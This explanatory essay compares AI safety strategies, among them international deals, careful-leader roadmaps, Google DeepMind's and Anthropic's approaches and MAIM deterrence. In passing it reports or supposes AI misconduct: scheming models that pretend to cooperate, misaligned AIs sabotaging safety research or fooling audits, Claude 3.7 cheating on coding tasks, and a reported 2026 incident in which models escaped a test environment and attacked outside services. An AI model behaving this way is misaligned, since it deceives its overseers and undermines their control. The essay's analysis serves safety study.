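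The AI Futures Project calls a full halt Plan S, for "Shut It All Down". It is sympathetic to the idea but doubts that a halt would last. Alexander cites the precedents of the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades before lapsing, and the Iran nuclear deal, which he says barely lasted two years. A deal also becomes harder to enforce over time, because better chips and algorithms might eventually allow dangerous training on the kind of hardware a university has, and because a covert project has longer to succeed.

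Plan A therefore aims to get as much as it safely can out of the deal while it holds. If the deal failed after three years, a world that had been advancing carefully would have had much better AIs helping with its alignment research than a world that had stopped with the AIs it had at the start.

Whether a deal should halt AI or let it advance depends heavily on how long the deal can last. As an invented example, suppose alignment takes 10 years if improving AI helps with the work and 30 years if AI is halted. Suppose also that the deal must last until alignment is solved, and that each year it has a 9 percent chance of collapsing or losing most of its force, which is close to what Eli Lifland, a co-author of Plan A, expects. The deal then has a 39 percent chance (0.91^10) of lasting 10 years and a 6 percent chance (0.91^30) of lasting 30, so letting AI advance is better unless doing so carries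 more than about an 85 percent risk of catastrophe. If the yearly risk of collapse is only 1 percent, the chances of lasting become 90 and 74 percent, and a halt is better once the risk from advancing exceeds 18 percent.

Supporters of a halt doubt the 10 years as well. Nate Soares of MIRI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects people who work with AIs on alignment to settle on wrong answers. He thinks that probably nobody can safely reach superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and that people are unlikely to listen to that answer. Other supporters say a ban on training new AI is easier to get right than a moving ceiling, because regulators have to judge correctly every time they raise the ceiling.

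Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that continued progress could also make a collapse of the agreement more dangerous. During the 2030s, more and more companies and countries would acquire the computing power and software for an intelligence explosion. If just one of them used the banned techniques, it might have superintelligence within a week, and any that feared this would be tempted to cheat first.

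Plan A aims to keep the progress reversible by having each side build its new data centres where the other could easily seize or attack them. China's would be in Canada, for example. This works better for the extra computing power than for the extra knowledge, because nobody can destroy a training method once developers have published it, and total research transparency requires them to publish. The MIRI draft would leave less to undo, because it restricts research as well as chips.

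The disagreement is partly about what to try first. Soares calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen. He doubts it would work as written, but thinks attempting it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S. Plan A accepts that a halt would be better if the deal were stable and if more capable AI did little for safety. MIRI's team would allow superintelligence eventually.

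### Which parts are recommendations?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher whom the AI Futures Project paid to criticise its drafts, describes Plan A as an optimistic forecast. In his essay "Selective Optimism", he complains that readers can't tell which events the authors want and which they included for realism. His main example is the handoff in 2040, only two years after alignment becomes a science in the story. That timing could be the best outcome the authors can imagine, the most realistic of the good outcomes, or the one they thought would persuade the most people. Ngo would want a far slower handoff and recommended removing every date after the deal.

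Mowshowitz replies that a story like this needs dates and that critics would have mocked the authors for leaving them out. But he also says the authors would prefer a slower handoff. This supports Ngo's complaint, since they still put the year in the title. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, responds by pointing to a supplement that shows which parts are aspirational and which are realistic. That is a good answer for people who read the supplement, but Ngo is also worried about those who will remember only that AI safety researchers recommended handing over power by 2040.

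Ngo also objects to building the plan around a race with China, and thinks a treaty would be sturdier if it rested on regulation that each country already had. Larsen replies that people in Washington already think of AI as a race. Kokotajlo has since moved closer to Ngo's view of what should come first. In an interview recorded in late July 2026, he says that America should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it.

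### The eight conditions in the two plans

Both plans address all eight conditions, though each covers some only briefly. The MIRI draft doesn't need a usable lead because under it everyone would stop at the same time.

| Condition | Plan A | Draft by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Slow enough progress | Argued: a takeoff model supports the story's dates, with a deal in 2029 and superintelligence in 2030 without one | Stated: sufficient "if implemented today", less effective later |
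| Warnings that lead to action | Stated: several alarming events convince the US government | Stated: leaders must first be mobilised, and the political will is missing |
| Usable lead | Argued: China accepts a tie because it is behind | Not needed: an American pause alone would gain about six months |
| Willing developers | Stated: the leading companies will probably oppose the deal | Stated: the law stops them, at a cost to industry |
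| Working verification | Argued: supplements cover monitoring and covert projects | Argued: AI chips are expensive and specialised, and few people have the research skills |
| Capable governments | Stated for the decision to seek a deal, argued for later years, when AI advises voters and politicians | Stated: governments have experience of restricting nuclear and chemical weapons research |
| Lasting US–China peace | Argued: the deal will weaken, so the plan prepares for its collapse | Stated: trust is low, so each side must be able to check the other |
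| Trustworthy controller | Argued: open research and many competing AIs prevent a monopoly | Stated: the halt may end with a globally monitored project, details open |

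## Plans that rely on one careful leader

Plan A and the MIRI draft can't begin until the United States and China agree to a deal. Plans in the second family start from what a single company or country could do without a deal if it reached powerful AI first.

### Less political will, less time

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, ranks plans by how much political will they need. Plans that need less political will also leave less time for safety work. He adds a Plan E for a world with hardly any political will.

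| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time gained | What they do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments together | About 10 years | Extensive safety work during a slow, controlled takeoff |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years | Concentrated safety work |
| C | The leading company | 2–9 months | Work on misalignment, then a quick and perhaps "janky" handoff |
| D | A small team inside a company | Almost none | Get safety research out of the AIs and prepare a plausibly safe handoff |
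| E | Almost nobody | None | Try to create political will |

The AI Futures Project uses the same letters, and its Plan A belongs in the top row.

Greenblatt estimates the chance of AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. *The current bottleneck is political will*, a forum post, gives his estimate for Plan D as about 45 percent and describes that plan as roughly today's world, with perhaps ten people in each company trying to put safety measures in place. The post argues that political will matters most, because moving from Plan D to Plan A would cut the risk by 84 percent. Greenblatt concludes instead that people should mainly work on Plans C and D, which makes company staff and leaders especially important.

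The same estimates can support either conclusion, depending on what people can change. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the world ends up in Plan D. Better work inside companies that lowered Plan D's risk from 45 to 40 percent would lower the total risk by 2.5 percentage points. A campaign for an international agreement would have to move nearly 7 percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A to lower the total risk by the same amount.

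In Plan B, the careful leader is a country. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) lists priorities for a project in which the government combines the AI companies. One is to measure progress on alignment well enough to halt before a catastrophe if that work falls behind schedule.

### How a company would spend its lead

Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen have since worked out Plan C in a supplement to *AI 2040*, which they call a very rough draft. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises the plan's scenario as one in which a responsible company leads, but rivals will overtake it within one to twelve months. The company's leaders are willing to slow down for several months to reduce the risk of takeover, but they are biased towards pressing on and would accept a large risk to improve their chances of winning.

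In the first phase, which has already begun, AI is too weak to threaten humanity directly or to transform safety research, so the company prepares. The second phase starts when AI speeds up the labour of AI research about threefold. From then on the AIs are very useful, but they might also be scheming (secretly working against their developers while pretending to cooperate). The company keeps them under control, gets as much safety research out of them as it can, and continues to make them more capable.

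The company pauses when its AIs are just capable enough that they could take over AI research and safety research if people trusted them. It stops making them generally smarter and uses most of its lead to align them and make them better at safety work.

The company then hands over to the AIs, which design their successors, deal with outside threats and make the strategic decisions. The company must save part of its lead for them, because they will also need time to work safely while less careful rivals catch up.

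Greenblatt and Larsen want to pause this late because a month with AIs that can do most of the research produces far more than a month with weaker ones. The distillation's writer points out that this argument depends on an assumption missing from the roadmap, that the danger before the pause is fairly low compared with the danger after it. The criticism is only partly right, because Greenblatt and Larsen acknowledge that going this far probably carries a substantial risk of takeover, and say they would accept some of that risk to have more time to make the handoff safe. But they don't show that this trade-off is a good one.

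A company with an unusually large lead could also pause earlier. Poor security could change the timing too. If China advances mainly by taking American models and methods, an American slowdown also slows China, and the United States keeps almost all of its lead. American companies could then slow to the pace China would keep by itself. This may be a realistic case. In an earlier interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo said security experts at major AI companies had told him that the Chinese Communist Party had probably already penetrated the companies and could take whatever it really wanted.

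After the handoff, somebody still has to deal with the rivals, whose own AIs may be misaligned. The leader can give away its alignment method, and rivals will use it if it takes few resources. If it takes many, rivals who are racing hard will ignore it, and the leader's AIs must then outpace them, get governments to restrict them, or sabotage them. Greenblatt and Larsen include the leading company taking over the world among the possibilities they list under sabotage. A lead of a few months is therefore useful only if the leader can turn it into something permanent.

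Greenblatt and Larsen don't claim that Plan C is safe. They write that misaligned takeover is "arguably the most likely outcome", which sounds more pessimistic than Greenblatt's 2025 estimates, where even Plan D had a slightly better than 50% chance of avoiding it. They also expect real companies to behave less reasonably than the plan recommends. Companies will probably make AI more capable too quickly, and then hand over to the AIs without deciding to, as people become too slow to follow what the AIs are doing.

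### Google DeepMind's five assumptions

The Google plan for which Dickens listed eight conditions is *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They consider artificial general intelligence (AGI) that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They describe their approach as a research agenda with many open problems.

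They also declare five assumptions of their own, give arguments for them, and explain how each one shapes the approach:

1. The current paradigm continues. Developers will keep improving AI with more computing power, more data and better algorithms, so safety methods should fit the way they train AI now.
2. There is no human ceiling. AI won't stop improving when it matches the best people, so people will need AI's help to supervise it. For example, two copies of a model could point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge.
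3. Timelines are uncertain. Powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so the approach has to be "anytime", meaning that the company could put it into practice quickly whenever it became necessary.
4. Progress may accelerate. AI that automates research could start a runaway feedback loop, so AI may also have to do more of the safety work.
5. Progress is approximately continuous. Capabilities won't make large jumps if computing power and research effort grow gradually, so developers can test their methods as they go and leave more distant dangers for later.

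Shah and colleagues also discuss what happens if the first assumption fails. If progress stalls, much of their research becomes less relevant, but the danger is also less pressing. If a new paradigm takes over, they will have to fundamentally rethink their approach.

The fifth assumption still allows very fast progress, because Shah and colleagues measure continuity against the inputs to AI research rather than calendar time. Suppose a tenfold increase in those inputs takes five years now and two months during a takeoff. Progress could be equally smooth in both cases, but during the takeoff the company would have only two months to notice and fix a problem.

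Their answer is to speed up safety research too. They expect AI to help safety and capabilities research about equally for the foreseeable future, because both involve running experiments and preparing data. They find it hard to predict whether this will last. In the longer term they rely on bootstrapping, in which AIs that people have already aligned do a better job of aligning the next generation than people could.

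Bootstrapping depends on the first of Google's two lines of defence. The second, which limits the harm from a misaligned model, can't make that model do its best on alignment research. Shah and colleagues add that a misaligned model might sabotage the research, and that this would be hard to prevent because novel research is hard to check. Greenblatt and Larsen are more hopeful, and plan to get useful safety research out of AIs that might be misaligned before the handoff.

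All five assumptions are about technology. Shah and colleagues say that governance is "equally if not more important" but leave it out of scope, along with races between developers. They acknowledge that if one reckless developer races ahead, restraint by the others may not accomplish much, but they don't explain what Google would do about this.

The researchers define misuse as a user causing harm against the developer's intent, and misalignment as an AI knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent. These definitions leave a less obvious gap, because a developer that deliberately used its own AI to seize power would fit neither. The researchers do say that their list of risk areas isn't exhaustive.

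In April 2025, Shah and colleagues described Google's Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, as the way Google put its strategy on misuse into practice. By December 2025, when *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) appeared, the framework also covered the likelihood and consequences of misalignment in its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. The evaluators found that Google gave more detail than other companies about what goes into these arguments, but no numerical level of confidence. Google also seemed to make its safety case after measuring a model's capabilities, and the evaluators wanted it made beforehand. The order matters if progress accelerates, because there will be less time after the measurement.

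### Anthropic's bumpers

A company may have to use AI before it understands alignment well enough to know whether its methods worked. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes catching and correcting mistakes instead of trying to rule them out.

Developers train a model and then audit it with methods such as examining its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If they see a sign of misalignment, they look for the cause, rewind the training and try again. Once the model passes, they release it and keep monitoring it. No single test is reliable enough, but Anthropic expects that about half a dozen good ones would together catch any dangerous misalignment in AI near the level of human experts. For example, when partly trained versions of its Claude 3.7 model cheated on coding tasks, the company noticed and adjusted the training, which partially fixed the problem.

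Anthropic bets that this process will end after fairly few attempts, and that a model that passes is very likely to be aligned. It warns that repeated attempts may select for models that can fool the tests, and that the size of this problem depends partly on how common misalignment is to begin with.

Suppose every aligned model passes the tests, and so do 5 percent of misaligned ones. If half of all attempts produce a misaligned model, the first model to pass has about a 5 percent chance of being misaligned. If 95 percent of attempts produce one, that chance rises to about 49 percent, even though the tests are just as good.

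The approach also depends on how long competitors and regulators allow a company to keep trying. Anthropic chose bumpers partly because competition may not leave developers years to build a full science of alignment, but the same competition could force a company to stop before it succeeds. Anthropic admits that each new attempt could be slow and expensive, in which case developers would still need "however much time is needed" to make early AGI demonstrably safe.

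### Why put the careful in front?

The first argument for these plans is that few people have to agree to them. Plan C needs the agreement of one company's leaders, while Plan A needs that of two rival governments. A single company can also adopt bumpers or Google's methods without anyone else's permission, and the companies behind these two proposals designed them for the way they already train AI.

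Another reason is that developers may build AI that can automate most AI research before any treaty exists. Anthropic thinks such AI could plausibly arrive within a couple of years of its proposal. Somebody will then have to decide how to train it and how far to trust it, and good methods would be useful even to people who had wanted a treaty.

Being in front also gives the careful company the strongest AI for its safety research. If AI made that research ten times as productive, the company could do five years' worth of today's work during a six-month pause. A safety group without access to such AI could not match that pace. The leader can also share what it learns. Anthropic says developers should publish the lessons from each warning sign, so that others can avoid the same mistake and governments know about the risk.

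A careful leader can still pursue an agreement. Greenblatt and Larsen want the company to use its AIs to make Plans A and B more likely. The AIs could design better ways to verify a deal, search for covert projects, and help demonstrate the dangers to governments. A company that succeeded might turn a lead of a few months into several years. But some of the other work Greenblatt and Larsen suggest for buying time, such as weapons for attacking data centres, could make an agreement harder to reach.

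### Does a careful leader speed up the race?

The main objection to these plans is that they intensify the race they are meant to manage. A company can't use a lead until it has one, so it must first build more capable AI at least as fast as its rivals. Its progress shows them what is possible and gives them a reason to hurry. Kokotajlo argues, in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that racing to superintelligence creates five huge problems, including mass job loss, a possible third world war and AIs that nobody can control. Competition also makes the lead easier to steal. Kokotajlo says companies avoid the security measures that might actually keep China out because those measures would slow them down.

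Any company can tell itself it is the careful one. If three companies each speed up to keep the other two from winning, all three can believe they are making the world safer while the race gets faster.

The usual reply is that the race already exists and the other companies would carry on if the careful one dropped out. Greenblatt and Larsen seriously consider dropping out, which they call "self immolation". The leader would stop making its AI more capable, let rivals overtake it, put everything into safety research, and offer the results to whoever was ahead. This would also signal to governments that the danger is real, and the signal would be credible because the company had given up its lead.

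They doubt that the new leader would use the research successfully, but they warn that this is a convenient belief for an AI company. They think chief executives would probably refuse to stop, and that stopping may look like the obviously moral choice in hindsight.

Whether the reply works depends on how much the careful company speeds up everyone else. Suppose a careless company would reach dangerous AI in four years if it had no careful competitor. With one, the careful company gets there in three years, but the competition speeds up the careless company, which gets there in three and a half. The careful company gains six months to spend on safety, while everyone else loses six months to prepare. This is a good trade if the main obstacle is research that powerful AI could speed up, but a bad one if it is passing laws or negotiating a treaty, which take as long as people need to agree.

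The reply is more convincing for a leading company deciding whether to stay in the race than for a company deciding whether to join it. The leader's rivals have already seen what it can do and reacted, and its leaving won't undo that, whereas a new entrant adds a competitor.

### The eight conditions in the three plans

| Condition | Plan C | Google DeepMind's approach | Bumpers |
|---|---|---|---|
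| Slow enough progress | Stated: safety work has only months | Argued: no large jumps, but no limit on speed | Stated: near-human AI should help with safety before stronger AI arrives |
| Warnings that lead to action | Stated: demonstrations of danger may persuade governments | Argued: continuity lets developers foresee new risks | Argued: tests have caught misalignment so far |
| Usable lead | Stated: 1–12 months | Silent: races are out of scope | Stated: competition must leave enough time |
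| Willing developers | Stated: the leader is responsible by assumption | Stated: all leading developers must adopt safeguards | Stated: companies may have to repeat expensive training |
| Working verification | Stated: AI may help build it for a later deal | Silent | Silent |
| Capable governments | Stated: regulation is one way to stop rivals | Stated: governance is essential but out of scope | Stated: regulation must allow enough time |
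| Lasting US–China peace | Silent, though sabotage is one option | Silent | Silent |
| Trustworthy controller | Stated: AIs might obey a political institution | Silent: the risks are defined against the developer's intent | Silent |

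## Plans that rely on deterrence or resilience

Plan C needs one company's leaders to be careful, and Plan A needs two rival governments to sign a deal and keep it. The third family of plans is meant to avoid both requirements by relying on deterrence or resilience.

### Why states might threaten sabotage

The best-known deterrence plan is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the US nonprofit Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

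They reason that a state with the only superintelligence could completely dominate its rivals, perhaps with weapons that make nuclear deterrents useless. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia, for example. They expect states to threaten each other's projects whether or not anyone recommends it, so they think it is more useful to make the threats orderly.

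The plan's main advantage is that an AI project is much easier to wreck than to protect. Frontier developers need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that they are hard to build underground. Security at most companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A government that can exploit these weaknesses doesn't have to trust its rival or stay ahead of it.

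Deterrence might also slow the race. A racing country tries to hold back its rival while speeding up its own work, but mutual deterrence slows both sides, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI*. They don't expect it to halt AI development permanently.

A simple model in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) supports part of the argument. It treats the race between the United States and China as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. The two economies grow fastest if the countries cooperate, but if they play only once, they sabotage each other. In general, players who expect to meet again can sometimes sustain cooperation, because each can punish the other later for a betrayal. The threat of punishment helps less if one successful bid for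 dominance would end the rivalry.

### From spying to missiles

MAIM begins with governments spying on each other's chips, data centres and AI scientists, which their intelligence agencies would want to do anyway. They look above all for an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does AI research with no people involved.

A state that suspects a rival of bidding for dominance starts with small steps, such as secretly spoiling a training run. It might then launch open cyberattacks, and attack data centres physically only as a last resort. With each step, the state signals that worse will follow if the rival continues. The sabotage comes before the rival can use its AI, so this doesn't depend on retaliation after an attack, as nuclear deterrence does. The risk of sabotage can deter by itself, even if the victim doesn't know who was responsible.

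Under the plan, governments would also exercise restraint. They would discuss what they would treat as a provocation and learn to distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that merely runs a consumer service. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid fortifying them so heavily that they seemed to be preparing a bid for dominance. Inspections could later supplement spying. The wider strategy also includes keeping advanced chips and dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and staying competitive in AI.

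Hendrycks and Khoja argue that rival states can get into AI projects now, as Barnett and Scher's version of the standoff requires, and that a developer would need significant time and effort to close the security gaps. This may change. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold for some years, until states can move to a verifiable system. By then the plan would look a lot like one from the first family.

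### Would a rival see the bid coming?

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that countries can reliably tell how close their rivals are to superintelligence. Spies can count chips, he argues, but may miss a better algorithm. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior US officials in January 2025 with R1, a model that cost considerably less to develop than its American counterparts. A breakthrough could also come faster than intelligence agencies can report it, and they would have to watch at least a dozen American labs, some with several sites. A spy who can see how close a rival is to superintelligence may also be able to steal its methods, which would speed up the race.

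Mistakes in either direction could be disastrous. In one of Arnold's examples, China stockpiles chips for a national cloud service and the United States mistakes this for a rush to build superintelligence.

An invented example shows how common such mistakes might be. Suppose American analysts examine 1,000 worrying signs, of which 20 come from real bids for dominance. If they recognise 90 percent of the real signs and wrongly flag 10 percent of the harmless ones, they raise 116 alarms, 98 of them false. A government that acted on every alarm would usually attack a harmless project, but waiting for certainty might mean acting too late.

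Leaders would have to make these decisions under great pressure. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that AI is harder to count than missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments could therefore disagree about which is stronger, and both might expect to win a war. A government might also enter a crisis without knowing that hackers were already inside its systems. Some analysts doubt that even superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, but an unfounded fear of a first strike could still make leaders quick to attack.

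Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is a fair answer to critics who compare MAIM with a calm world, but it is less convincing if governments are calmer than the theory predicts. The RAND analyst Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China yet seems to expect one sudden, decisive moment. If he is right, a declared policy of sabotage could create the fear it is meant to manage.

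Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND had already argued in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025) that even a credible threat of sabotage might not deter a state, because stopping its programme would leave it about as badly off as losing the programme to sabotage. Mazarr adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A state that reached superintelligence before the attack could also block it.

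Suppose a state would gain *W* by winning, would lose *C* more by being sabotaged than by stopping voluntarily, and has a chance *p* of avoiding sabotage. Trying to win is worthwhile if *pW* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. If *C* is almost zero, almost any chance is enough. If *C* is one ninth of *W*, the state needs better than a 10 percent chance.

In effect, Hendrycks and Khoja answer that *C* is larger and *p* smaller than RAND thinks. An aggressive state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research, and the protection would reveal its plans. They add that MAIM can be useful without stopping superintelligence, if it steers states away from the riskiest methods. But they describe the prize as total geopolitical power, so *W* could be so large that even a large *C* would not deter a state.

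The critics also object that nobody can say where the red line is. Hendrycks and Khoja name the recursion as one line and argue that a vague line can also deter. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested that threshold.

The comparison is limited because a power grid failure is obvious, while companies automate research gradually and mostly out of sight. David Abecassis of MIRI objects that the last stretch might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years, and that better monitoring would let states set earlier red lines. MAIM can start without a signed agreement, but it needs a slow enough takeoff, a clear view of what the rival is doing, and leaders who don't panic.

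### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect no sudden bid for dominance. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society gradually as people found ways to use them. A hospital, for example, can't rely on a better diagnostic model until it has tested the model, trained its staff and settled who is liable for mistakes.

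In the future that Narayanan and Kapoor call their median outcome, people and organisations stay in control of AI, and controlling it becomes a growing part of their jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor give no probabilities for this outcome.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that governments should make reducing uncertainty a main goal of policy and rely on resilience to deal with catastrophic risks. It opposes drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence, and argues that such measures would make things much worse if AI is a normal technology. For instance, if governments let only a few licensed companies build advanced AI, everyone would depend on those companies' security and good judgement.

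Their advice has changed little since. According to their newsletter, they published a companion guide in September 2025 and are expanding the essay into a book. On slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan says AI's transformative effects will happen "over decades". On catastrophic risks, he says "we have work to do but we're on track", and he advises policymakers to improve resilience and help AI spread.

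A critic replies in *AI is not normal technology* that gradual early effects don't show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. The critic still thinks the policy may be right, because a country must not slow its defences while its adversaries improve their attacks.

Slow adoption also protects people less than it seems to. In July 2026, according to the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of a test environment, take over a company computing cluster and attack outside services. No customer had adopted these models, so slow adoption couldn't have prevented the attack. The damage fell far short of a catastrophe, which somewhat supports Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence that society can cope. But criminals can use a new hacking tool without waiting for approval, while a hospital may need years to install better security.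 Slow adoption therefore delays defences as well as benefits, and a resilience plan works only if institutions adapt before attackers get too far ahead.

### Resilience between rival powers

Mazarr proposes replacing MAIM with resilience. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, unevenly across fields, so that no single moment gives one country total power. Under his plan, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also watch foreign AI closely, keep up in AI development, and prepare all of society for AI-enabled attacks.

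The preparation Mazarr advises includes hiding, dispersing and defending AI infrastructure so that nobody could expect to destroy it in a first strike. This conflicts with MAIM, which keeps projects visible and vulnerable. If America followed Mazarr's advice and China followed Hendrycks's, China might see the new defences as the start of a bid for dominance.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a plan similar to Mazarr's. They would make the AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, their RAND colleague Jackson (2026) adds an economic reason. If damaging AI incidents become a permanent feature of life, a country's gain from AI is what remains after subtracting the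 cost of those incidents.

### Preparing for several futures

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI research. The Institute for Progress examined their request in *Preparing for AI Research Automation* (2026) and found evidence that companies are automating more of their research, but less evidence of how much this will speed up AI or how dangerous that would be.

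It therefore looks for measures that are cheap or useful even if the danger never comes. They should target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and let existing AI keep spreading. They also shouldn't penalise the more cautious companies and countries, or create a regulator that somebody could easily misuse. The 23 recommendations include these:

- Congress gives the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year and lets it place staff inside AI companies.
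- Companies publish more about how far they have automated research, and Congress requires reports of incidents and protects whistleblowers.
- CAISI and industry develop verification technology and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre.
- Government agencies strengthen defences against cyberattacks and biological threats.
- America tightens its controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to extend its lead, while using talks with China to prepare joint safety guidelines.

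CAISI would also draft thresholds for dangerous research automation. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power into new applications of AI, or into safety and resilience. The institute doesn't claim that it is time to do this yet.

Much of the programme consists of "shaping actions", in RAND's terms, because it aims to build the verification and government expertise that other plans assume. Hospitals and power companies need better cybersecurity anyway. But requiring measures to be worthwhile in many futures excludes expensive ones that would be worthwhile only in a severe takeoff.

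The programme relies on pacing to handle a severe takeoff. The Institute for Progress says pacing is impossible without a state authority that companies, the public and other governments trust. It also reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect to fully automate AI research by 2028. If they are right, Congress and CAISI have about two years to find the money, hire the experts and agree on the thresholds.

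| Condition | MAIM | *AI as Normal Technology* | Institute for Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow enough progress | Argued: a recursion would take months to years | Argued: effects take decades to spread | Stated: acceleration may be quick, so preparation starts now |
| Warnings that lead to action | Argued: spies can spot a bid, and states will want to stop it | Stated: predictions can show whether AI is behaving normally | Argued: disclosure and expert staff would help officials respond |
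| Usable lead | Not needed: rivals stop anyone from exploiting a lead | Not needed: no single leader has to protect the world | Stated: a longer American lead buys time |
| Willing developers | Argued: the threat of sabotage discourages risky research | Argued: organisations want AI they can control | Stated: companies should disclose more and shift resources if necessary |
| Working verification | Argued: spying comes first and inspections later | Not needed: there is no deal to check | Argued: the technology needs public and private investment |
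| Capable governments | Argued: security agencies already understand the stakes | Stated: governments must build resilience | Argued: institutions are inadequate, so Congress should fund them |
| Lasting US–China peace | Argued: gradual escalation and regular talks limit conflict | Silent | Stated: the two countries can prepare guidelines together |
| Trustworthy controller | Argued: sabotage denies any state sole control | Argued: control stays with many people and organisations | Stated: automated research could concentrate power in one company |

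## Is progress slow enough for the plans to work?

A plan has enough time if its slowest step can finish before AI becomes too capable for that step to help. Most of the slow steps depend on people, so better AI does little to shorten them:

- Treaties. The United States and Russia spent about a year negotiating New START, the nuclear arms treaty they signed in April 2010, and it came into force ten months later.
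- Verification hardware. Alexander's estimate for Plan A was one to two years. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report that makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, puts checking the rules for data centres at "a few years" of serious effort. One scheme it describes includes installing special hardware in the data centres.
- Laws. The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, more than three years after the European Commission proposed it.
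- Alignment research. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, Kokotajlo says this will probably take more than a year, and perhaps more than a decade.

Governments can take some of these steps at the same time. If a treaty and its hardware each take two years, working on both at once takes two years, while ordering the hardware only after the treaty is signed takes four.

Four years may be too long. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, and his forecasts have been getting earlier. At the start of 2026, his median for AI that could take over a company's coding was late 2029, and the AI Futures Project brought it forward within three months. But in Plan A, the president proposes the deal in 2029. On Kokotajlo's own forecast, there is about an even chance that a takeoff will have begun before the president can open negotiations.

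### Six months of policy

Suppose a government gives itself six months to write a rule on automated AI research. If that research runs at four times its old speed, two years' worth of progress happens while officials write the rule. At ten times, five years' worth happens.

The problem is worse if the research is still speeding up. Say it runs at twice its old speed for the first two months, four times for the next two and eight times for the last two. The six months then contain 28 months' worth of progress (4 + 8 + 16), more than half of it in the last two months. A rule based on what officials knew after four months would miss most of it.

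A fast takeoff would hurt plans that rely on governments more than plans that rely on laboratories, because safety research might speed up along with AI capabilities, but lawmaking and diplomacy would not.

### Signs of a speed-up

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's current tasks can measure.

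That limit matters because a test that has become too easy for models can't show whether they are improving faster. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it takes almost two years to go from 16 hours to 160, which is about a month of work. If it doubles every four months, it takes just over a year. A two-year programme to build verification hardware would finish roughly on time at the slower rate and about a year late at the faster one. The horizon also doesn't measure how well models do work that is hard to mark, such as choosing which research to pursue.

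Anthropic has tried to measure the change within the company on a scale from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where AI works alone. At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it can do most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. It did none of the measured work entirely alone.

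This is a large change in six months, but it doesn't measure speed. If Claude had done its 26 percent instantly while people did the rest at their old pace, the whole would have gone only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the work it doesn't lead, or smaller, because people have to check what it does. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. The index also has weaknesses. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* lists the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to judge AI's work.

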